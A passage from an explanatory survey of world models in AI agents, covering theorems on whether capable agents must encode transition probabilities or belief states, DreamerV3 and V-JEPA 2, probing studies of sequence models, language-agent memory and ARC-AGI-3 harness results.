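| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | Turn right |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Turn left |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | Turn left |

As $k$ increases, an optimal robot switches from turning right to turning left at $k=8$. Dividing 8 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.8, which happens to be exactly right. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could still turn right at $k=8$, because the 0.38 chance of success from turning right is more than half the 0.62 chance from turning left. At $k=9$ it has to turn left, so the estimate is either 0.8 or 0.9.

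For a transition with probability $P$, the error of the estimate $\hat P$ is at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Each trial takes two steps of the goal and the opening action takes one, so 25 trials need a depth of 51.

| Probability $P$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | Bound at depth 51 | Bound at depth 501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.100 |
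| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.007 |

Even an agent that is only a tenth as successful as the best possible one must contain a fairly accurate model if it maintains that standard on goals with hundreds of steps. The model may be less accurate for rare events. At depth 51, the error bound for an event with a probability of 0.01 is twice that probability, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. Guaranteeing an error below 0.005 would require a depth of about 880. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with limited goals need to learn only the more common transitions.

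### Immediate goals and an experiment

A companion theorem covers agents whose goals must all be achieved in the next cycle. The choices of an optimal agent of this kind reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. If the robot always pushes the left door when asked to get through a door at once, its choice is optimal if the left door opens 90% of the time and the right door 80%, but also if the figures are 2% and 1%, or if both doors are equally bad. The choice shows at most which door is better. An agent's choices depend on the actual probabilities only when it has to weigh up sequences of events.

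Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each of several levels of experience, then measured the average error of the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Error with goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
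| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's requirement for any useful failure rate. The method still worked well because the agents performed well on average. Beyond a depth of about 100, longer goals hardly reduced the error, and the remaining error seems to come from the agents' own limited knowledge. After 10,000 steps, an agent has tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials gives a typical error of about 0.03.

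However, each of these agents already had an explicit model, which it had learned from its experience and used to plan. The experiment shows that the method can recover a known model from behaviour alone, even when the agent doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, but it isn't evidence that an agent built without a model acquires one.

### Is the recovered model inside the agent?

Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. The theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model but, as they note, leaves open whether the agent uses it, for instance to plan.

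An outsider can recover transition probabilities from an agent that follows a lookup table, even if no entry in the table is a probability and no part of the agent predicts anything. The environment in the experiment has 2,000 possible transitions (20 states, 5 actions and 20 next states). With 25 trials for each, the method tests 26 values of $k$, so 52,000 entries are enough to record the better first action for every combination of transition and $k$. Another 400 entries can record how to head for each state from every other. After its first action, an agent with this table keeps returning to the state in question and repeating the action under test, without having to count. It performs optimally on every goal the method uses, and an outsider can recover all 2,000 probabilities from it.

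Working out those 52,000 entries required enough experience to determine the probabilities approximately. To this extent, the theorem's lesson about learning holds whatever the agent's internal structure. An agent can't become broadly competent over long sequences of goals without acquiring the corresponding information about the world. But engineers still have the main practical reason to use model-free training, because they don't have to design the model or make the agent plan with it.

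In Newell's terms, the table contains knowledge with very poor access. If someone oils the door so that it now opens nine times in ten, an agent that stores the probability can change one number, and every later plan will use the new value. The agent with the table has to find and reverse several of its 26 answers about that door. The theorem applies only to the agents' choices at one moment, so it can't distinguish between them, but they would differ greatly in how fast they learn.

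The table becomes unworkable if the agent has to handle every possible goal instead of only the convenient ones. With only two states, two actions and a depth of three, there are more than $2^{4096}$ goals, a number with over 1,200 digits. No physical agent could store a separate answer to each, so a general agent has to calculate its answers from something smaller, and a set of transition probabilities is an obvious candidate. This argument from limited memory makes an internal model likely in a very general agent, but it is not part of the theorem, which holds without it.

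Richens and colleagues also hope to use their method for safety. If people cannot build an accurate model of a complex environment in which a trained agent performs well, they could extract one from the agent and use it to check the agent's plans. Under the theorem, the extracted model improves as the agent becomes more capable, which is when people would need it most. The present method is far from achieving this because it needs a list of the environment's states, and an environment with only 30 independent yes-or-no facts has about a billion states, or $10^{18}$ pairs of states. The method also depends on the agent treating each artificial goal as it would a real one.

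### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem requires an agent to be deterministic and see everything, which excludes most real robots. Cifuentes (2026) removed both requirements in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

Recovering a model from an agent that chooses at random is harder. If the robot tosses a coin between its two bets, its chance of success is the average of the two chances, which is at least half of the better one. The robot can therefore keep its failure rate at or below 0.5 without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes proved that whenever the failure rate is below 0.5, a model can be recovered by looking at which action the agent takes more often, but the guarantee is weaker. For $P=0.5$, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 51, the error bound rises from 0.105 to about 0.19.

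Cifuentes also used goals with only two alternatives, so the agent has fewer to manage. By contrast, "at most 12 openings in 25 pushes", written as a list of sequences, has 16,777,216 alternatives, one for each order of successes and failures. In a two-alternative goal, the robot can bet, for example, that the door will fail on the next push or that it will open $m$ times in a row. If the door fails one time in five, an optimal robot prefers seven openings to one failure (0.210 against 0.200), but one failure to eight openings (0.200 against 0.168). Those two choices place the failure probability between 0.188 and 0.203. For deterministic agents with a fixed failure rate above zero and below 0.5, the error of this method shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, apart from a logarithmic factor, whereas the original bound shrinks only with $1/\sqrt n$.

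The extension to hidden states is the most surprising of his results. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. After its opening bet, the robot can wander at random and will eventually push the door the required number of times, without knowing that it has done so. It uses its knowledge only to choose the bet. But if every state looks the same, the robot can't have learned the probabilities from its own observations, so somebody must have built them in. The theorem describes what such an agent would have to contain, but doesn't show that experience could produce one.

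Cifuentes acknowledges that this depends heavily on the goals. If they referred to observations instead of true states, an agent that could see nothing would be optimal without knowing anything about the world. He also thinks a penalty for taking too long might make the result false, since wandering at random would no longer be optimal. Real tasks usually have both features. For example, the delivery robot's owners want the parcel to arrive today, and they want the robot to notice when it has arrived.

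### What an agent must remember

For an agent with hidden states, it is more natural to ask what its memory must distinguish. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved that good average performance under uncertainty requires a memory that works like a belief state. Earlier theory had shown that belief states are enough for optimal control, but not that an agent needs them. His theorems assume only low average regret, the shortfall from the best possible performance, whereas Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent meets a standard for every goal.

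Nayebi's proofs turn prediction into bets with two possible results. The delivery robot shows why this constrains memory. After one failed push on the left, the probability that the left door is locked is 5/6, and after one failed push on the right it is 1/6. Suppose these histories are equally likely and the robot has to bet on which door is locked. If its memory is the same in both cases, it bets the same way in both, or picks at random with the same odds, and wins half the time. The best possible robot wins 5/6 of the time. Any robot whose probability of winning is less than 1/3 below that must have different memories after the two histories.

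This argument doesn't specify the form of the memory, which could even be the robot's parking place. It also doesn't require the agent to distinguish histories that call for the same bets. The result limits what the agent's state abstraction may discard, even if the agent's designers never thought about beliefs. For particular mixtures of tasks, Nayebi derives further structure, including lasting variables that track which regime the agent is in. He compares these variables to functional primitives of emotion, which goes well beyond what the bets require.

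*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) applies a similar argument to the agent's memory instead of its policy. Richens and colleagues give the agent a goal, and their proof compares its responses to different goals. The later paper removes the goal label, so the agent has only its own stream of experience. Because this input doesn't identify which world the agent is in, any information about that has to be in its memory.

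### Coping with a changed environment

All of these agents face new goals or hidden facts in a world whose rules stay the same. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) earlier studied agents that must cope with changes to the environment itself. They proved that an agent with low regret across a large set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of how its data arise. For an optimal agent, the model is exact.

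A causal model contains more than transition probabilities. Suppose a lamp above the left door is lit whenever the door is locked, and the two always change in the same cycle. The lock might control the lamp, or the lamp's circuit might control the lock. A robot can predict both perfectly, and achieve any goal in this corridor, without knowing which. But if someone breaks the lamp, the robot needs to know which controls the other to predict whether the door will now open. Richens and colleagues use a similar argument to show that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

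The result also explains why Brooks's robots are not counterexamples to either theorem. The theorems apply to agents that do well across a large family of goals or changes, and they imply very little about an agent that reliably does one job in one kind of place. Allen could work in a rearranged room, but it had one fixed set of behaviours and could not be given a different task.

### Two senses of having a model

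The heater and the agent with the lookup table have models in nearly opposite senses. Under Virgo and colleagues' theorem, the observer supplies the rules by which the room changes, then interprets the heater's state as a belief about whether the room is currently warm. Richens and colleagues' theorem lets the observer infer the environment's rules from the choices of the agent with the table. But it assumes that the environment's state is known at every moment, so it gives the agent no beliefs about anything it can't see.

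The theorems also differ in what could prove an attribution wrong. One guarantees some belief map for any agent that regulates its environment, but observers may disagree about which map to use. The other recovers transition probabilities, which are facts about the environment, so anyone can check the recovered values against it. Richens and colleagues stress this contrast when they discuss an older theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, under which an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it had beliefs and desires. They point out that one can sometimes assign beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts at random, though acting at random requires no knowledge of the world.

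Their method can also recover an agent's false beliefs. If the agent pursues its goals competently by the standards of its own model, the same questions reveal that model, with the same bound on the error. For instance, a robot that overestimates how often the door sticks would switch its bets too early, and the recovered model would contain the same overestimate. But this version assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, so it can't be evidence that the agent has one.

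To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to change something inside the agent. If they flip the robot's stored bit and the robot goes to the other door, the bit was guiding its behaviour. Richens and colleagues see a risk that even this kind of test is circular. Researchers who use it to look for a world model expect the agent to respond to the altered bit as it would to an altered world. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent that responds well to enough alterations of the world must already have a causal model of it, so the test may assume what it is meant to show.

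## Learned world models and memory in current AI agents

Some agents have a world model that engineers built as a separate neural network, so researchers don't have to infer it from the agent's behaviour. The best-documented example is DreamerV3, which learns more than 150 tasks, from video games to simulated robots, with the same settings. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe its three networks: a world model that predicts the results of actions, a critic that estimates the reward still to come, and an actor that chooses what to do.

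### The state inside DreamerV3

The world model describes the present situation with two sets of numbers, $h$ and $z$. If $x_t$ is the camera image at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action, then

$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad z_t\sim q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t),\qquad \hat z_t\sim p(\hat z_t\mid h_t).$$

The recurrent state $h_t$ summarises the past. When a new image arrives, the encoder $q$ combines it with $h_t$ to produce a set of discrete codes, $z_t$. The predictor $p$ predicts those codes from $h_t$ alone. Other parts of the network use $h_t$ and $z_t$ to reconstruct the image and predict the reward.

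Suppose the delivery robot has pushed the left door once and failed, so the probability that it is locked is 5/6. A second push should then fail with probability $5/6+1/6\times1/5$, or about 0.87. Dreamer's predictor can arrive at 0.87 only if $h_t$ has preserved the first failure in some form, although Dreamer is not explicitly instructed to store the number 5/6. The recurrent state can therefore work like a learned belief state, though training is not guaranteed to find a good one. The state also stays the same size however long the history gets, with 8,192 numbers in the version that played Minecraft.

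The training procedure minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}+0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}.$$

The first term is large when the reconstructed image or the predicted reward is wrong. The other two measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's codes and the predictor's output. $\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}$ trains the predictor to match the encoder, while $\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}$ trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict. The sum closely resembles the variational free energy of active inference, which also combines an error in explaining the observation with a divergence between two beliefs.

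An encoder trained too strongly for predictability would discard anything random, including the lamp that shows the caretaker's coin toss, as Hutter's code-length formula did. Dreamer avoids this by not penalizing either divergence when it is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). A fair coin toss carries only 0.69 nats, so the encoder can record the lamp without penalty if the rest of the image is predictable.

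### Training on imagined sequences

The actor learns from sequences that the world model generates, each starting from a state in the agent's stored experience. The actor picks an action, the world model updates $h$, and the predictor supplies the codes that the encoder would normally produce from an image. After 16 steps, the critic estimates the reward that would follow. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic estimated.

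When Dreamer acts in the real environment, its actor chooses each action directly from the current $h$ and $z$, without looking ahead. While acting, Dreamer needs its world model only to keep track of the present. MC-AIXI-CTW, by contrast, simulates hundreds of futures before each action.

In Minecraft, Dreamer takes 20 steps per second, so an imagined sequence covers 0.8 seconds of play. A reward $n$ steps away counts for only $0.997^n$ of its value, which is about 0.37 at 17 seconds and practically nothing at 20 minutes, roughly the time an experienced player needs to find a diamond. Dreamer can still learn to find diamonds because it receives a reward at each of 12 milestones, such as making a wooden pickaxe, and because the critic passes value backwards from one short sequence to another. Dreamer therefore uses its world model to store what actions do over the next second and its critic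 to store which situations are worth reaching.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the preprint of the same work, give detailed scores.

| Test | Dreamer | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, average reward after 100 million steps | 9.1 | IMPALA 7.1, Rainbow 6.3, PPO 5.1 |
| 57 Atari games, median score relative to a human player | 830% | MuZero 693%, PPO 180% |
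| 16 ProcGen games with random levels, normalised average | 66.0 | PPG 64.9, PPO 42.8 |

All ten Dreamer agents trained on Minecraft found at least one diamond, and none of the rival agents did. Yet by the end of training, Dreamer found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. Each training run took about nine days on one graphics processor, whereas expert players need 20 to 30 minutes to find a diamond, according to Scientific American (2025). The agent used no human demonstrations, but it had milestones chosen by people, a count of every item it carried and simplified commands for crafting tools.

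In another of the preprint's experiments, performance on 14 tasks fell far more when image reconstruction no longer shaped the world model's states than when reward prediction no longer did. This is good evidence that an agent benefits from learning about its surroundings in general before it knows which details will bring a reward.

Dreamer's memory may be its main weakness. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) suggests that the recurrent state retains too little over long periods, which could explain why Dreamer still rarely obtains diamonds. But Dreamer also has to explore for a long time to find its first diamond, and the low success rate alone isn't enough to tell these two causes apart.

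Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds by training only on recordings of the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe it as the first agent to do so. The actor still practises inside the world model, but the model's accuracy matters even more because Dreamer 4 can't correct mistakes by playing the game during training. If the model wrongly predicts that a wooden pickaxe can break diamond ore, for example, Dreamer 4 can't find out by trying it.

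### Predicting features instead of pixels

Dreamer has to reconstruct the whole image, including details that no agent could predict or use, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement. The system hides parts of a video, converts the visible parts into lists of numbers called features, and predicts the features of the hidden parts. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as a shift from generating every detail to learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant.

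If a model is trained only to predict features, its encoder could make every prediction perfect by giving all videos the same features, which would then contain no information. V-JEPA 2 discourages this by taking its targets from a second encoder, whose weights are a slowly changing average of the first encoder's and are not directly adjusted to reduce the prediction error.

The features are more abstract than pixels but not more compact. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, which is 196,608 numbers, the robot version of V-JEPA 2 produces 360,448 features. The advantage is that the encoder can leave out unpredictable detail. This could also be a drawback, because such details, like the caretaker's lamp, sometimes matter, and training gives the encoder little reason to record them.

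Assran and colleagues trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. It learned how scenes tend to change but not how a robot's commands change them, since most videos contain no record of commands. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of robot arm video, along with the arm's position and the state of its gripper. The new predictor takes a sequence of actions and predicts the features of the resulting image.

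To give the robot a goal, a person supplies a picture of it. If $z_k$ is the features of the current image, $s_k$ is the position of the arm and $z_g$ is the features of the goal picture, the robot looks for the actions that minimise

$$\mathcal E(a_{1:T})=\lVert P(a_{1:T};\,s_k,z_k)-z_g\rVert_1.$$

The system samples many action sequences, keeps those whose predicted result is closest to the goal, samples again around them, and repeats this several times. It then carries out only the first action, takes a new image and plans again. A small error in the model therefore affects only one movement before the next image can reveal it.

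The researchers tested V-JEPA 2 in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. In three reaching tests, the robot's gripper came within 4 cm of its goal. The robot could also pick up objects and put them down elsewhere, but for this the researchers outlined the plan with two intermediate pictures, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination. V-JEPA 2 found the individual movements, and the robot worked towards the first picture for 4 steps and the second for 10 before switching to the final goal.

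### What sequence models learn from prediction alone

Engineers designed Dreamer and V-JEPA 2 to contain world models. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token, a short piece of text, and this objective does not explicitly include modeling the world. Some of the first evidence about whether language models learn a world model anyway came from experiments with the board game Othello. Researchers trained networks on lists of moves without showing them a board. They then trained simple models, called probes, to read the position of the pieces from the networks' internal activity, and the probes could recover much of the board.

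A probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. The result also depends on how researchers label the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues got different results when they labelled each piece by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was, instead of by colour, although both methods describe the same position.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how a network uses what it has already learned when it is trained on a new task. They gave every Othello position a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few labelled games, and examined its predictions for other games. If the network represents games as board positions, it should give the same label to two games that reach the same position, and often different labels to games that reach different positions. They ran the same test on a corridor with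 five places, where the only moves are left, right and staying put.

| Network | Corridor: same place | Corridor: different places | Othello: same board | Othello: different boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without earlier training | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer trained to predict moves | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) trained to predict moves | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |

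A perfect score is 1. Training the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict Othello moves barely changed its first Othello score and lowered its second, although about 90% of its preferred moves were legal. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. In the corridor, for example, the three inner places all allow the same moves, so a network can pick a legal move without tracking which of the three it is in.

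Such a network does eventually need the current position to make its predictions, because the next few moves may reach a wall. But a transformer can reread all the earlier moves for each prediction, so it can work out the position when it becomes relevant. A recurrent network has to carry that information forward in a state of fixed size. This may be why the recurrent network did so much better in the corridor, though Vafa and colleagues did not test that explanation.

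In their best-known experiment, they trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted planetary positions almost perfectly. When they trained it further to predict gravitational force, it did poorly. They searched for the formula that best summarised its force predictions and found a different one for each sample of solar systems. In one sample, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a planet's mass and not on distance. A comparison model that received the true positions, velocities and masses recovered Newton's law every time.

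In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of this failure to how the data were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so before training nothing in the network marks bin 3,000 as next to bin 3,001. Even after training, the best linear readout of position from the tokens was imprecise, which makes it hard to calculate a distance and therefore a force.

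Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from its own small errors. They also varied how many past positions the network received. With 100 positions, it represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, it represented the force better than the shape.

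The two-position case is easy to understand from the equation of motion. If $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position relative to the sun and $\Delta t$ is the time between observations, then approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1}=2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}-\Delta t^2\,\frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\lVert\vec r_t\rVert^3}.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. For example, on a circular orbit of radius 1, with $GM=1$ and $\Delta t=0.2$, a planet that was at $(0.980,-0.199)$ and is now at $(1,0)$ would move in a straight line to $(1.020,0.199)$. Gravity pulls it back by 0.04 to $(0.980,0.199)$, which matches the true orbit to three decimal places. A network that sees only two positions has to calculate something equivalent to this pull, while one that sees a hundred can fit a curve and continue it.

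This is strong evidence that the failure in the earlier experiment was not a general limit of transformers, but weaker evidence that Liu and colleagues' network would pass the earlier test. They looked for the force with probes and did not check whether the network used it on new problems. They also chose a window of two because they already knew Newton's law. The longer window, which produced the ellipses, gave more accurate predictions, so an engineer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen it. With either window, the network had one narrow task, so the theorem that general agents encode world models does not apply to it.

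### Concepts that a model is ready to express

Researchers who probe for boards and forces must know in advance what they are looking for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic started instead from the words the model can produce. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures the average effect of internal activity on the model's later output across many contexts. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes the result as the set of concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize". For instance, if a pattern of activity generally makes the word "locked" more likely later on, the lens can detect that concept before the model writes the word.

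Gurnee and colleagues argue that these concepts work like the global workspace that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a small set of contents available for report, deliberate reasoning and flexible use while most processing stays automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them to a mental image or a plan that a person can describe and control. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache locate the reported workspace in a band of the model's intermediate layers. If this interpretation is right, a network has developed, without anyone designing it to, something like the shared central representation that Brooks deliberately left out of his robots.

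The lens measures influence on outputs, so it comes closer than a probe to showing which information the model uses. But it averages over many contexts, so it doesn't prove that a concept affected one particular decision. Proving that would take a direct test, such as flipping the robot's stored bit. Because the lens works through words, it may also miss knowledge that has no word, such as a learned rule for how a door handle turns. Hugging Face's *J-Space* points out that the lens also doesn't settle whether the model has experiences.

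### How language-model agents remember

A language model's weights hold what it learned in training, and they normally stay fixed while it works as an agent. Anything it learns during that work has to be in its context window, the text it can read at one time. While everything fits, the agent has its complete history, like AIXI. When the window is full, the simplest solution is to drop the oldest text, but the agent then loses distant events, as it would with a context tree of limited depth.

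Many agents instead use compaction, which replaces older text with a summary that the agent has to write before it knows which details will matter. The summary is a state abstraction in ordinary language. After 500 pushes, the delivery robot's summary might read "The left door was locked on about half of all mornings." Like the frequency and confidence in NARS, this summary omits the order of events, so it would not show whether the lock changed sides every night.

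An agent can also save notes and programs in files and open them later. With retrieval, a search system finds stored passages related to the current situation and copies them into the context window. The agent keeps the full log this way, but a passage helps only if the search finds it. Anyone with access to the files can also tamper with them.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by the organisation ARC Prize, describes an agent using such notes. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra recorded what it learned in a compact notation of its own. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, what it is carrying and the direction it faces. Other notes recorded the rules of the game and plans several steps long.

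In a separate set-up that let it run code, Astra wrote programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened. These programs are explicit models in separate units, similar to the schemas in schema-based learning, but the agent created them itself while playing.

### Did better memory produce the 99.9%?

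ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, returns its actions to the game and determines what it can read. The Standard harness lets the model select which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's system for managing context, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

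| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the same level, the scores differ by 35.9 points with maximum effort and 45.1 with high effort. The model and the games are the same in each row, so how the agent keeps its history has a large effect on the score. With maximum effort, the adapter run cost about a third less, $17,332 against $26,098.

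However, the adapter changes two things at once, and ARC Prize did not test them separately. If Astra produces no hidden reasoning at the setting "none" (first row), the adapter has no reasoning to preserve, and compaction or another of its features must account for most of the 61.5 points. Only a run with one feature switched off could confirm this.

OpenAI had made a similar comparison in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI explains that the official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Preserving the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. Again, OpenAI gives no separate figure for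 each change.

OpenAI also says that it trains its models with their reasoning retained and long conversations summarised. A harness without these features removes information and puts the model in a situation unlike its training, so part of the gain may come from restoring familiar conditions. Similarly, a person used to working from their own notes would probably do badly on the first day without them, even at a task that others manage from memory.

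Even with better memory from both settings, Sol scored well below Astra. Those scores come from different sets of games, so the comparison is fairer on the Standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. But its headline overstates the harness's role, since Astra also scored far higher than Sol when both used the same one.

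### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, a co-author of the V-JEPA 2 paper, has argued for years that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. He wants machines to learn mainly by observing the world, and to plan with a model that predicts abstract features. *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* names his programme and Fei-Fei Li's work on spatial intelligence as the two central to research on world models.

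One of LeCun's arguments is that a language model is more likely to go wrong the longer its answer gets, because it produces one token at a time and each depends on those before it. If every token has an independent chance $e$ of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of $n$ tokens stays on course with probability $(1-e)^n$. For an error rate of one in a thousand and an answer of 1,000 tokens, this is about 37%. The argument's weak point is its assumption that errors are permanent. An agent that checks its work can correct a mistake, as Astra did when it compared its predictions with the game. Liu and colleagues' orbit model was also much more stable after training with noisy inputs, which taught it to recover from errors.

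His other main argument is that text contains too little information about the physical world, while a young child learns from an enormous amount of visual input. But a four-year-old has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours, and V-JEPA 2 trained on more than 60 times as many hours of video. People still had to divide the task of moving an object into three steps for it, each shown as a picture. The amount of visual experience therefore can't fully explain what children can do, although children also choose where to look and what to touch.

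The ARC-AGI-3 results are strong evidence against the claim that language models can't build and use a model of an unfamiliar environment. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. However, the games are deterministic and have fixed rules and goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence. The games also involve no continuous movement, friction or touch, so they don't test LeCun's argument in the physical settings where it is strongest.

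His supporters could also reply that Astra is more than a language model, because it has had further training in reasoning and uses software to manage its memory. That would defend the claim about pure text prediction but make it much less relevant to the agents companies now build.

### What data from a body adds

V-JEPA 2 learned the effects of commands from robot data. Suppose the delivery robot watches a video of an arm pushing a door that doesn't open. It can't tell whether the motor received a weak command or the door was locked. Recorded commands remove that ambiguity. Under 62 hours of robot data, added to more than a million hours of ordinary video, were enough for simple movements in new laboratories. Dreamer 4 also learned what its controls do from a small amount of data with recorded actions, and learned most of the rest from unlabelled video.

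The comparison of V-JEPA 2 with two other robot systems, Octo and Cosmos, doesn't isolate the value of robot data, because the systems also differ in architecture, training goals and ways of choosing actions. Octo learned by imitating recorded actions, while Cosmos generates video. Octo started from more than a million recorded robot movements, and V-JEPA 2's action predictor used about 23,000. All three systems usually managed to reach a position, but they differed more in handling objects. To measure what robot data adds, researchers would have to keep one system fixed and vary the hours of robot experience.

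None of these experiments answers Brooks's objection about dexterity. V-JEPA 2's robot had a camera, a two-fingered gripper and a record of its own position, but the model received no touch data.
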